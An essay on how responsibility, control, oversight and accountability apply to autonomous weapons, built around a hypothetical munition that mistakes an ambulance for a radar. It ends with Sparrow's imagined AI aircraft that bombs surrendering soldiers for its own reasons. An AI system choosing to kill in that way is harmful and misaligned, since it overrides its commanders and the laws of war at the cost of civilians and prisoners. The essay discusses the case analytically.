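# Accountability, Responsibility, Control and Oversight in Autonomous Weapon Systems

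## Autonomous weapons, and what control and oversight of them mean

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have used some of these weapons for decades, including missiles that home on radar signals and systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Governments have discussed rules for them in Geneva for more than ten years, under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Much of the argument is about who has a duty to prevent a wrongful strike (responsibility), who can steer or stop the weapon (control), who checks on its users (oversight) and who must explain what happened (accountability). People often treat these terms as near synonyms, although one may be properly in place for a strike while another is missing entirely.

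In a hypothetical case, a commander launches a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Its task is to find and strike air-defence radars within a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for 40 minutes. It recognises radars by their radio emissions. In the thirty-first minute, it picks up a signal from an ambulance carrying a transmitter, mistakes it for a radar signal, dives and destroys the ambulance.

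At least five people have a role in this weapon or its use. A designer wrote the software that distinguishes radars from other sources of radio signals. A legal reviewer examined the munition before the state bought it. The commander chose the area, the time limit and the kind of target. An operator launched the munition and stayed at the console. A minister answers for the armed forces in parliament.

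Responsibility covers both the duties these people had beforehand, such as the designer's duty to test the software on civilian transmitters, and the answerability, blame or liability they may face afterwards. Control is the power to direct or limit what a person or system does. The commander used some of this power when setting the area. Oversight is supervision and review by someone who can check and correct the weapon and its users, which is the legal reviewer's job. Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, that can question the account, judge it and impose consequences.

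### What makes the weapon autonomous

The definition at the head of this section follows the wording of the US Department of Defense. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats that wording as the model of a "standard view" shared by the Red Cross and many scholars. Recent United Nations talks have produced a similar characterisation for lethal systems. On this view, the only test is whether a weapon can select and engage a target unaided. The weapon need not be sophisticated, so a purely mechanical device can qualify, and even a landmine does. A weapon with an abort button still qualifies if it would carry on when nobody pressed the button.

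The weapon does leave the class if a human does the selecting. Had the operator picked out one particular radar on a screen and the munition merely flown to it, the munition would have been semi-autonomous in the terms that Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Dutch government advisory committee, takes from the US directive of 2012. (Boutin files semi-autonomous weapons under autonomous ones, which sits awkwardly with the definition.)

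Lundgren and Wood start from the standard view but argue that it is too broad. Taken literally, it covers combat dogs. It also covers a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and posts messages to them, if "engage" can mean that. And because it depends on what a system *can* do, a strict reader could argue that a weapon stops being autonomous when it breaks. They therefore add the words "machine-based" and "if properly functioning". The second addition matters for accidents, because the rules should still cover a munition with a faulty classifier.

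Other definitions are much narrower. British doctrine in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the definition was chosen to make that statement true, and Britain has since softened it. Such a strict definition would exempt the invented munition from any rule on autonomous weapons, even though it killed the ambulance crew. The broad definition is better for questions about who answers for a strike. Its drawback is that a reader learns very little from the word "autonomous" alone about how much the humans left to the machine.

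One remedy is to consider a weapon's functions one at a time. Military planners divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The invented munition performed the first five and left people to assess the damage. Lundgren and Wood point out that a weapon raises far fewer worries if it only tracks a vehicle that a human has already identified. They also think weapons against objects are less fraught than weapons against people, since a machine can often recognise a type of equipment by a very distinct marker. That seems generally right, but the ambulance example shows a limit, because a radio emission is a good marker of a radar only while nothing else nearby emits in a similar way.

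The other remedy comes from the theory of artificial agents. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, hold that autonomy is a relation with three terms: *x* is autonomous about a goal with respect to *y*. It therefore makes no sense to call something autonomous without specifying the goal and *y*. In the invented case, *x* is the munition, the goal is the destruction of radars in the area, and *y* is the operator. Changing any term can change whether, or how far, *x* counts as autonomous. The munition was autonomous with respect to the operator about which signal to attack, because the operator had no part in that selection. It was much less autonomous with respect to the designer, whose software fixed in advance what would count as a radar.

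Castelfranchi (2011) adds, in the lecture slides *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, that *x* may be autonomous from *y* in one context and not in another. For example, a munition depends on its operator for targets when the operator chooses each one over a radio link. If enemy jamming cuts the link and the munition then chooses its own targets, it has become autonomous from that operator without any change to its hardware.

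Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, had earlier divided autonomy into executive and motivational autonomy. *Frontiers of Autonomous Systems*, a set of teaching slides by Omicini (2018), briefly defines both. An agent has executive autonomy if it can achieve a given goal by itself. It has motivational autonomy if its goals are in some way its own rather than imposed from outside.

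Present weapons have at most executive autonomy. The munition determined its own search pattern, which signal to attack and when to dive, but not whether there should be an attack on radars, where, or for how long. Omicini reproduces a four-level scale from the Pentagon's planning document for unmanned systems from 2011 to 2036. Even at the highest level, "fully autonomous", a system receives its goals from humans and turns them into tasks. A system that learns may revise its strategies for reaching a goal, but a human still sets that goal. Lundgren and Wood's definition of autonomous systems in general also requires that they pursue processes in service of a goal "set by a human deployer".

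It is less clear how reassuring this is. Whether something counts as a goal or a means depends on how it is described. Relative to the order "strike radars in this area", attacking one particular vehicle was a means, but for the people in the ambulance that choice was the decision that mattered. Castelfranchi's slides allow for this, since they list "instrumental" goals, which an agent arrives at by planning how to reach a further goal. The order "strike radars in this area for 40 minutes" leaves a munition some latitude, and "protect the column" would leave it much more, yet in both cases its autonomy is merely executive. If a weapon has only executive autonomy, a human set its goal, but how much else a human decided depends on control.

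### Control: the loop, the relation and the timing

For an engineer, control is a feedback loop. A sensor measures the device's output, *y*, the controller compares it with the goal, *r*, and the device acts to reduce the error, *e* = *r* − *y*. The controller has to bring *e* towards zero and hold it there, without overcorrecting so much that the system becomes unstable. A thermostat does this with the temperature of a room, and the munition does it with direction. The seeker measures the bearing of the transmitter, the guidance computer compares that bearing with the munition's heading, and the fins move until the two agree.

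By this standard, the strike on the ambulance was a complete success, because the munition flew exactly where its guidance sent it and the error fell to zero. But nothing on board measured the more important difference between the transmitter and a lawful target.

Lundgren and Wood quote the control theorist Panos Antsaklis as saying that "every autonomous system is a control system", because such a system always has goals and a mechanism for reaching them. A more autonomous weapon therefore contains more control in the engineer's sense, although its operator may well have less control in the everyday sense. A manufacturer and a lawyer who both say that a weapon is "under control" may mean different things.

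In its everyday, social sense, control means power over the conduct of someone else, or of a system that someone has sent to do a job. Political scientists have worked this out in most detail for public bodies, where a "principal" (such as a government) delegates a task to an "agent". In *Accountability, Control and Independence*, a study of European Union agencies, Busuioc counts as control every means by which a principal directs, steers or influences an agent's decisions, and sorts these means by when they are used.

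*Ex ante* control is exercised before the agent acts. It consists of the mandate, which sets out the agent's powers and tasks and the boundaries within which it may act independently. The area, time limit and class of target set by the commander are controls of this type, and so is the designer's list of signals that count as radars.

In ongoing control, the principal directly steers the agent while it is at work, which reduces the agent's discretion. In the invented case, an operator would exercise this control by watching the munition's video and calling off the dive. *Ex post* control comes afterwards and consists of finding out whether the agent stayed within its mandate, discussing the matter and evaluating it. Busuioc equates this type of control, and no other, with accountability. An order or a budget cut also directs conduct, but it does not require anybody to explain anything.

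Busuioc also defines an agent's zone of discretion, roughly, as the powers the principal has delegated minus the control instruments the principal can still use. This definition carries over well to weapons. The munition had the power to attack any radar in an area of a hundred square kilometres for 40 minutes. If the operator had no means of recalling it, its zone of discretion during the flight included all the powers delegated to it.

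A commander who cannot steer a weapon in flight can therefore partly compensate by delegating less. If the weapon is limited to five minutes and to an area one kilometre across, around a radar that scouts have already seen, an ambulance is much less likely to turn up. Boutin similarly argues that some of the critical human decisions about autonomous weapons might move to earlier stages, such as design, testing, purchase and the decision to deploy. Developers can design the software and its displays so that people understand them. Commanders can ask about a system's reliability and technical specifications before they use it, and can arrange for monitoring. The argument is persuasive, particularly for weapons that work too fast for anyone to follow. But *ex ante* control covers only what somebody foresaw, and no map that the commander studied beforehand would have shown the ambulance driving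 into the area in the twenty-fifth minute.

Busuioc's main empirical finding is also relevant, though it concerns EU agencies rather than weapons. The agencies were under much more ongoing control in practice than on paper. Most writers had read the founding regulations and concluded that the agencies were independent, but some of the agency directors and management board members Busuioc interviewed described how the European Commission controlled them. The Commission typically had only one vote on the board, yet it could give warnings in preparatory meetings or withhold money, and proposals it disliked did not go ahead.

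With weapons the discrepancy is likely to run the other way. An operator may have an abort button, a screen and written authority to use both, and still be unable to do much with them. Boutin gives two reasons. A system may choose its target from millions of data points in a split second, which leaves the operator little usable information and little time. Operators are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Boutin concludes that nobody can expect the person who fires such a weapon to control or supervise a complex data-driven system in any meaningful way. According to the Pentagon's planning document, a human could still step in at the "fully autonomous" level, though possibly after significant delays.

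The comparison with public agencies fails in one respect. Busuioc accepts an agent that works free of ongoing control provided that it must account for itself later. An agency can do so through a director who appears before the European Parliament, but a munition cannot account for itself, and in this case it no longer exists. Any *ex post* control therefore has to apply to the people around the weapon, using whatever records it sent back.

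### Oversight before and after the event

An operator's control, where it exists, acts on the munition, while oversight also covers the operator, the commander and the procedures they follow. Oversight comes from someone in a position to correct them. It differs from accountability because an inspector can read a weapon's flight log and recommend a change without requiring anyone to justify their conduct.

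Some oversight is supervision before an attack. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the Protocol to determine, when they acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The legal reviewer in the invented case did this work. A diligent reviewer would have asked what else in a war zone emits signals like a radar's, and might have refused approval or attached a condition, such as a ban on use near hospitals. Boutin wants states to also test at this stage how well people can work with each system. Other oversight is review after an attack, to establish what the munition attacked and why, and whether the commander's limits were reasonable.

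Oversight also varies with the position of the overseer. In *Holding International Institutions Accountable*, the lawyer de Wet distinguishes vertical, horizontal and intermediate oversight. The study concerns bodies such as Interpol and the World Bank, uses "oversight" as a synonym for accountability, and limits it to review after the fact. The three positions also make sense without those restrictions.

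In vertical oversight, a higher body in a hierarchy may question how a lower one used its powers, and may impose sanctions that range from criticism to overruling the decision. Interpol's Executive Committee, for example, can overrule its Secretariat. In the invented case, the commander's superior would be the vertical overseer.

In horizontal oversight, campaign groups, journalists or members of the public examine what an institution has done, without being its superiors. Their sanction is usually pressure or public shaming. De Wet's examples include the World Bank's disclosure rules, which open some of its documents to outsiders. Reporters who photograph the wrecked ambulance and trace the munition's serial number would also be exercising horizontal oversight. They can embarrass a ministry but cannot order it to change anything, so if oversight requires an ability to correct, this is oversight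 only in a weak sense.

In intermediate oversight, an independent body outside the chain of command of those it examines does the checking, but it gets its authority from a higher body and reports to it. For example, the World Bank department that investigates fraud and staff misconduct is separate from the regular staff and answers directly to the Bank's president. A military equivalent would be an inspectorate that reports to the minister or to parliament and can enter any base and demand any log.

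An overseer can rank higher in the hierarchy and still be ineffective. De Wet found most of the arrangements in the study rather weak, especially vertical ones in which the higher and lower bodies had the same members. The worst example was the UN committee that kept the sanctions list for Al-Qaeda and the Taliban. It reported regularly to the Security Council, but the same states sat on both, so in effect the committee reported to itself. Military review can have the same weakness. If the superior who reviews the ambulance strike also approved the area and the time limit, the review is likely to find that both were sensible.

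### One without the other

Two variations on the invented case show how control and oversight differ. In the first, the operator has clear video, enough time, and a working abort key. But nobody reads the logs, no superior asks about the attacks that did or did not go ahead, and the unit files no reports. The operator has control but works without oversight. If she calls off three doubtful attacks and lets a fourth go ahead because her shift is ending, no one will find out or correct the habit.

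In the second variation, the munition has no link to the operator after launch, but the armed forces have a capable inspectorate, which read the test reports before the weapon entered service. The day after the strike, the inspectorate obtains the launch records and the signal data the munition sent before impact, and establishes that the software confuses this model of transmitter with a radar. It can order the whole type out of service. The inspectorate had oversight of the weapon and its users but no control over the strike, because it could not have changed the munition's course in the thirty-first minute.

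An order to ground a weapon is itself an exercise of control, so control and oversight can be distinguished only relative to a particular strike. For the next mission, the inspectorate's order is the strictest possible form of *ex ante* control. But it came a day too late for the ambulance, and the only controls in force while the munition was in the air were the designer's list of signals and the commander's limits on area, time and target.

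## Accountability as the duty to explain one's action to a forum

The inspectorate grounded the munition but did not make anyone answer for the ambulance strike. Its decision did not settle whether the designer, the legal reviewer, the commander, the operator or the minister owes an explanation, or to whom. That depends partly on what each of them had a duty to do beforehand, so it helps to define accountability as part of the broader concept of responsibility.

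### Five senses of responsibility

The Dutch philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel distinguishes five senses in which a person can be morally responsible, according to *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a 2015 book by van de Poel and several colleagues. Responsibility as a virtue and as an obligation concern the future, while accountability, blameworthiness and liability concern something that has already happened.

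In Van de Poel's formal definition of the obligation, *A* is forward-looking responsible for *X* to *B* if *A* owes it to *B* to see to it that *X*. *A* and *B* are people or organizations, and *X* can be a task, an action, an outcome or an area of authority. In the invented case, *A* could be the designer, *B* the civilians who live where the munition flies, and *X* the outcome that the software does not mistake a civilian transmitter for a radar. Including *B* matters because one person can owe conflicting things to different people. The commander owes it to the troops to ensure that enemy radars stop working, and to civilians to ensure that none of them dies by mistake. A larger search area is better for the troops but worse for the civilians.

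"Seeing to it" requires more than hoping for *X* but less than guaranteeing it. *Responsibility beyond Control* (Van de Poel and Sand, 2023) uses an analysis by the political theorist Robert Goodin, in which *A* must be satisfied that some process will bring *X* about, check from time to time that the process still works, and change or replace it if it doesn't. *A* need not do the work in person. It seems possible to meet the obligation even though *X* fails. A designer who tested the software against every civilian transmitter on the market, and kept testing as new models appeared, may have done everything required even if the ambulance carried a model that nobody had listed.

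A commander who launches a munition without a radio link can neither check the process nor change it afterwards, so the checks made before launch have to be good enough to replace the later ones. If they are not, the commander has taken on a responsibility that nobody could fulfil, and should not have launched the munition.

People show responsibility as a virtue when they take on such obligations voluntarily and with judgement, amid competing demands. For example, an operator shows it by asking, without being ordered to, whether ambulances in the area carry transmitters.

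The book proposes that one way people acquire these obligations is by being in the best position to bring *X* about. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that such a person might do more good elsewhere. This is a fair objection to the theory, but it matters less for armed forces, which mostly assign such obligations through roles.

Van de Poel's general definition of backward-looking responsibility is that *A* is responsible for *X* to *B* if it is fitting for *B* to hold *A* responsible for *X*. Because "responsible" appears on both sides, the definition is not very informative until one specifies what *B* may do. *A* is accountable if *B* may demand an explanation, blameworthy if *B* may blame *A*, and liable if *B* may require *A* to put things right, for instance by compensation or repair.

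Liability may not depend on blame. Van de Poel and Sand report that H. L. A. Hart tied moral liability to blame, while Tony Honoré thought that causing the harm could sometimes be enough. If a state compensates the families of the ambulance crew because its munition killed the crew, but denies that anyone was at fault, it acts on Honoré's view.

### When it is fitting to demand an account

Van de Poel sets three conditions for holding someone, *A*, accountable. Under the capacity condition, *A* must be a moral agent, able to act responsibly. Under the causality condition, an act or omission must connect *A* to the outcome. Under the wrongdoing condition, there must be a reasonable suspicion that *A* did something wrong. For van de Poel, these conditions establish only that *A* owes an account. *A* is to blame only if the account contains no reasonable excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion.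 Other writers have treated conditions like causality and wrongdoing as conditions for blame.

The munition caused the deaths more directly than any person did, but it does not meet the capacity condition because it cannot understand a demand for reasons. Its log entry, "classified as radar", is evidence that a person can use when giving an account.

The required strength of the causal connection depends on what *A* failed to do. Suppose the manual requires operators to check a list of protected sites before launch, and the operator skipped the check. She breached a specific duty, but she is accountable for the deaths only if the breach caused them. If a moving ambulance would never have appeared on the list, skipping the check did not cause the deaths.

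The designer's position is worse. If the designer had to ensure that the software did not confuse civilian transmitters with radars, and never tested for this, the failure to test and the confusion are together enough to hold the designer accountable. Nobody has to prove that a test would have caught the mistake. Van de Poel finds it implausible to require such proof and points out that it can be hard to establish. The difference between a duty to achieve an outcome and a duty to follow a procedure matters for autonomous weapons, since years may pass between a decision about software and a death. It suggests that armed forces that want people to answer for such weapons should give them duties of both kinds.

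A person can owe an account without deserving blame. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of someone who suddenly slaps another person in the middle of a conversation. The victim may properly ask why. If the slapper has a condition that causes seizures, blame may be out of place, but the question was still appropriate. Demanding an account requires only a reasonable suspicion that the other person had control, whereas blame requires that they actually had it. Van de Poel and Sand's standard for control is what the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call guidance control, which requires that the action come from the agent's own capacity to respond to reasons and that the outcome depend in the right way on the action.

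The operator in the invented case is in much the same position as the slapper. Investigators learn that she was at the console and did not press the abort key, so they may ask her why. She shows them that her video froze 20 seconds before impact, and that until then the screen had displayed only the symbol for a radar. If this is true, she is blameless, although she still owed the explanation. But if the commander knew that ambulances used the road and kept the search area unchanged to save planning time, an honest account will contain no excuse, and the commander will be blamed.

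Under this scheme, a reasonable suspicion also shifts the burden of proof, so the operator must show that she is not to blame. That seems right for a military inquiry and for moral demands between people. It does not apply in a criminal trial, where the prosecution normally has to prove guilt and the accused may stay silent. Criminal trials are unusual among forms of accountability in this respect, although they are the first example many people think of.

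A person's feelings can also differ from what others may fittingly demand of them. Van de Poel discusses Leslie Robertson, an engineer who worked on the World Trade Center. In a television documentary, Robertson asks himself whether he feels guilty about the collapse and starts to nod. On one interpretation, the nod means that he takes the blame, while his spoken answer concerns whether others could properly blame him. The operator may likewise feel guilty for years about a strike for which nobody could fittingly blame her.

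### Bovens's definition, element by element

Van de Poel's conditions determine when a demand for an account would be fitting, but not whether anyone is in a position to make the demand and insist on an answer. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article on the European Union, addresses that question. It treats accountability as a relationship with two parties, an actor and a forum. The actor is under an obligation to explain and justify particular conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and there may be consequences for the actor.

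The *actor* can be an individual or an organisation, so both the commander and the armed forces qualify. The *forum* must be a specific person or body, such as a superior, a minister, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. After the ambulance strike, a military board of inquiry could be the forum for the commander.

The *obligation* can be formal, as when regulations require the commander to report every civilian death; informal, as with press conferences; or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. But the actor must not be free to give whatever account they like. To *explain and justify*, the actor must do more than supply data such as "The munition struck a vehicle in the thirty-first minute." They must give a justification that the board can test, such as "I allowed 40 minutes because these radars stay silent for half an hour at a time."

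The board must therefore be able to ask *questions* about whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. It may ask why the area had to be ten kilometres across, or whether anyone had asked the local hospital about its routes. It must also be able to pass *judgement*, which can be favourable. The commander must face possible *consequences*, such as a reprimand, prosecution or a ruined reputation. The board need not impose these itself. Bovens notes that ombudsmen usually cannot enforce their findings and rely on parliament to put pressure on a minister.

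Several common responses to a bad strike fail this test. A ministry that puts the complete flight log online is being transparent, which gives forums material but does not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. A ministry that asks aid organisations to comment on next year's targeting rules is inviting participation, which concerns future policy. If the minister reads out a statement and leaves without taking questions, there is no debate. A superior questioning the commander behind closed doors does pass the test, if the superior can act on the answers or refer them to someone who can. In *Public Accountability*, an earlier handbook chapter, Bovens (2005) reserves the word "public" for account-giving that citizens can follow, so this questioning would not count as public accountability.

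Accountability under this definition is retrospective, though in practice the line between it and prior control is thin. Bovens mentions that ministers may have to justify their position to a parliamentary committee before they leave for negotiations in Brussels, and may have to change it if they fail to convince the committee. A commander who must defend the search area to a legal adviser before launch is in a similar position. But the adviser is reviewing a plan, and there is not yet a strike to account for, so it is clearer to call this oversight or *ex ante* control.

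### A virtue or a mechanism

A defence ministry that says it is committed to accountability usually means something vaguer than a duty to explain its actions to a forum. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality of people or organisations that act openly, fairly and responsively, from accountability as a mechanism, the arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account. Politicians like the word because it sounds good. Bovens cites Melvin Dubnick's survey of bills before the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, which found 50 to 70 in each two-year term with "accountability" in the title. Most of these bills rarely used the word again and did not define it.

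A commander can have the virtue of accountability without being subject to the mechanism. For example, a commander might write a frank report on the ambulance strike and send it to everyone who might care, though no body has the task of reading it or the power to ask about it. The mechanism can also apply to a commander who lacks the virtue, such as one who says as little as possible and resents every question, but has to appear before a board that can compel answers.

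Bovens doubts that anyone can write a single standard for accountability as a virtue, because what counts as accountable conduct varies with role, institution and period. In most European parliamentary systems, people expect politicians to respond to the media, and civil servants to be loyal to their political masters and avoid public appearances. A serving officer is closer to the civil servant. Accountability as a mechanism is easier to study, because an outsider can establish from regulations and records whether a forum existed, what it could ask and what it could do. This makes it the more useful concept for comparing weapons cases, although a board with every formal power may still hear a poor or dishonest account.

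### Six forums and five pairs of hands

The 2007 article sorts accountability into five types by forum: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. The 2005 handbook chapter also lists five types, but has organisational accountability, meaning accountability to superiors, in place of the social type. This difference is important for armed forces because the superior is the forum a commander faces most often, and Bovens had described organisational accountability as indispensable to all the external forms. Combining the lists gives six types, each with a possible forum in the ambulance case.

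| Type | Possible forum after the strike | What it would probably ask |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | The commander's superior | Did the commander follow orders and procedures? |
| Political | Parliament, questioning the minister | Should the armed forces use this weapon at all? |
| Legal | A criminal court or court martial | Did anyone break the law? |
| Administrative | An inspectorate, ombudsman or audit office | Were testing and purchase in order? |
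| Professional | A disciplinary body for engineers or lawyers | Did the designer or the legal reviewer work to professional standards? |
| Social | Aid organisations, the victims' families, the public | Why did this happen, and could it happen again? |

Some of these forums have clearer standards than others. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous type, because courts apply detailed standards that existed before the event. Political standards are looser, and politicians sometimes settle on them only afterwards. The 2005 chapter gives the example of Derek Lewis, the head of the British Prison Service, who lost his job after IRA prisoners escaped, even though he had met almost all the targets in his contract. A defence minister could similarly lose office over the ambulance even if everyone had followed the rules.

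Professional accountability is probably the weakest point for the designer. Doctors answer to disciplinary tribunals, but Udo Pesch has argued that engineers have no clearly defined forum and that their codes of conduct often lack robust institutions to back them. Social accountability is also doubtful, because Bovens leaves open whether interest groups and citizens' panels are full accountability forums, since they often cannot judge or impose sanctions. The ambulance crew's families can ask why it happened, but perhaps nobody is obliged to answer them.

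An actor who answers to several forums faces what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The superior may praise the commander for striking quickly, while the inspectorate may criticise the same haste. The forums, in turn, face the problem of many hands. At least five people contributed to the ambulance strike, and an outsider will struggle to work out who did what. Bovens lists four ways to deal with this. A forum can call the organisation to account as a single actor, as a court does when it orders the state to pay without deciding which of the five made the mistake. It can start at the top and let the minister answer for everyone, while the lower ranks answer to their own superiors. It can pick any member of the organisation to answer for the whole, which is quick but hard to reconcile with ordinary ideas of guilt. Finally, it can judge each person by their own contribution.

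Bovens considers judging each person by their own contribution the most morally adequate approach. It is also the most laborious, and in the munition case it might produce five small faults that seem out of proportion to the deaths. The other three approaches make it easier to get an answer, but they risk punishing people for what others did. A sensible division would let the minister or the armed forces explain the strike and would reserve punishment for individuals whose own conduct deserves it.

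### Why control is the wider concept

Some political scientists define accountability in terms of control. For Arthur Lupia, an agent is accountable to a principal if the principal can control that agent. In *Pathologies of Accountability*, Koppell (2005) treats controllability as only one of five dimensions of accountability, along with transparency, liability, responsibility and responsiveness. On that dimension, if X can induce the behaviour of Y, then X controls Y and Y is accountable to X. An organisation could do well on controllability and badly on the other four dimensions.

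Bovens argues that accountability is a form of control, but that not all forms of control are accountability mechanisms. People also exercise control through orders, directives, financial incentives, laws and regulations, none of which by itself makes anyone answer to a forum. A regulation that banned such munitions near hospitals would be control, and so would a threat to cancel the manufacturer's contract. Some of the disagreement over whether accountability and control are the same may come from language. The French *contrôle* has a narrower, more reactive meaning than the English word, and Bovens notes that French, Spanish, German and several other languages have no exact equivalent of "accountability".

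The ambulance case supports Bovens. If the operator steered the munition by joystick all the way to its target, she would have complete control over it, so by Lupia's definition the munition would be accountable to her, which is absurd. Lupia was writing about politicians and officials, so this hardly refutes the definition, but it is a good reason not to apply it to weapons. A more serious problem for the definition is that accountability can exist without control. A court that tries the commander two years after the strike had no power over the choice of search area at the time, yet the commander must answer to the court.

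Accountability may not always be a form of control. It usually controls conduct through anticipation, as when a commander who expects hard questions about civilian deaths chooses a smaller area. A munition cannot anticipate questions, so accountability can influence it only through the people who design, buy and launch it. Some account-giving also has little to do with controlling anyone. Bovens describes how war crimes tribunals and truth commissions can give victims a platform and help to end a tragic period. If the war were over, the munition out of service and the commander retired, an inquiry into the strike could still have every element of the definition, although it would hardly affect the commander's future conduct. A public inquiry does teach other officers what to expect, as Bovens could reply, but that makes control a common effect of accountability rather than part of its meaning.

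### Whether the definition needs sanctions

Bovens agrees with Richard Mulgan and Kaare Strøm that accountability requires the possibility of sanctions, although some scholars think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. A forum need not punish anyone, but unless sanctions are possible, the actor is only supplying information. Bovens replaces "sanctions" with "consequences", partly to include ombudsmen, who often cannot impose formal penalties, and partly because a forum may reward good conduct.

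The change makes the requirement easy to meet, perhaps too easy. Bovens counts having to give an account in front of television cameras as a consequence in itself. On that reading, the requirement is automatically met by any televised hearing and excludes only private explanations that have no further consequences. Informal consequences can still be grave, however. Bovens cites the British weapons expert David Kelly, who killed himself after having to testify before two parliamentary committees in 2003 about his contacts with the press.

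Strong sanctions can also make the account less informative. Bovens observes that accountability produces learning only if the process is relatively safe for those involved, because otherwise they turn to defensive routines. An operator who expects prosecution will say as little as she can about the frozen video, and the armed forces may never learn that their screens freeze. Keeping the threat moderate, or separating the inquiry that seeks causes from the one that punishes, could reduce this problem. But some consequences should remain possible, because a commander who faced none, whatever the board concluded, would have little reason to tell it anything awkward.

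### Forums that never delegated anything

One could also object that the definition merely restates the older principal-agent idea, which underlies Busuioc's study of European agencies. Strøm's *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (2000) applies this idea to parliamentary government. Voters delegate to parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to officials, and each is accountable to whoever delegated to them.

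Bovens accepts that in political accountability the forum is often the actor's principal, but points to forums that are not. A court did not delegate the commander's powers, and a bar association did not appoint the legal reviewer. One could stretch principal-agent theory by treating the court as the agent of a public that is everyone's ultimate principal. This works tolerably well for a national court but badly for a foreign or international one, which may try officers of a state whose voters have delegated nothing to it.

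The ambulance crew and their families lived on the other side of the front line and had delegated no powers to the commander. If they have a claim to an explanation, it is because the strike killed or bereaved them. A theory that bases accountability on delegation cannot account for that claim, but Bovens's definition can, once a body exists that can ask for the explanation on their behalf.

### What philosophers mean by accountability

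Many philosophers use "accountability" for something much closer to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* cites Gary Watson's observation that "holding responsible" is not a neutral expression, since people typically use it when blaming someone. David Shoemaker goes further and, according to Heyndels and De Mesel's *On Shoemaker's Response-Dependent Theory of Responsibility*, equates blameworthiness with negative accountability, to which the appropriate response is a kind of anger at the agent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* also discusses accountability in terms of when praise or blame is fitting.

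The operator explained the frozen video, and the board cleared her. She was accountable throughout in Bovens's sense, and gave a good account, but she was never accountable in Shoemaker's negative sense because anger at her was never fitting.

Van de Poel's usage lies between the two. Like Bovens, he separates owing an account from deserving blame, but under his wrongdoing condition nobody owes an account until there is a reasonable suspicion of fault. Bovens requires no suspicion, since officials often have to report regularly whether or not anything has gone wrong. If regulations require a commander to justify every launch to a superior, the commander is accountable in Bovens's sense even for launches that hit radars as intended. Bovens's sense has a practical advantage when a weapon can make mistakes without anyone noticing. If the munition had destroyed an empty van with the same transmitter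 a week earlier, routinely having to justify the launch might have exposed the confusion before the ambulance drove into the area.

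## Sparrow's imagined war crime and the responsibility gap

A board investigating the ambulance strike could clear the operator and still blame a commander who knew about the road, or a designer who never tested the software on civilian transmitters. Some philosophers think more advanced weapons could leave such a board with nobody to blame. They call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but nobody fittingly can be. The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which is mostly about civilian machines.

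### Machines that learn

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. A manufacturer's operating manual specifies what the machine will do in normal use, which transfers control of it to the operator. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. Responsibility goes to whoever had control, which for Matthias requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.

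Some accidents with ordinary machines are nobody's fault. In Matthias's example, a NASA technician steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Society bears the loss. Matthias then supposes that the rover learns. It films each stretch of ground it crosses, stores the images with an estimate of how difficult the crossing was, and uses these records to choose later routes. It falls into a hole again, but this time the operator gave no command that led there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on data it collected after it reached Mars.

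On this view, programmers lose control gradually. A programmer can read and correct every line of a conventional program. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so people can only test how it behaves. A system that uses reinforcement learning keeps adjusting itself by trial and error while in service, so the tests go out of date and some errors are unavoidable. Matthias imagines a lift system of this kind that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the optimum, but could not have predicted this particular wait. Matthias does not think a statistical guarantee helps settle who is responsible. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

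The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in use. If engineers had trained the radar-hunting munition's neural network and then frozen it before delivery, they could have tested it on as many transmitters as they liked. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point". Much of the later dispute is about whether it is different.

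### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar idea to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in the orders. The aircraft had reasons for the attack. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers who were watching. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should be tried when there is no pilot, and argues roughly as follows.

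1. It is permissible to use a weapon in war only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, because they could neither control nor predict what an autonomous weapon would choose.
3. The commander cannot, because the commander's orders influenced the weapon's choice without determining it.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is no other candidate.
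6. So nobody can justly bear responsibility for these deaths, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

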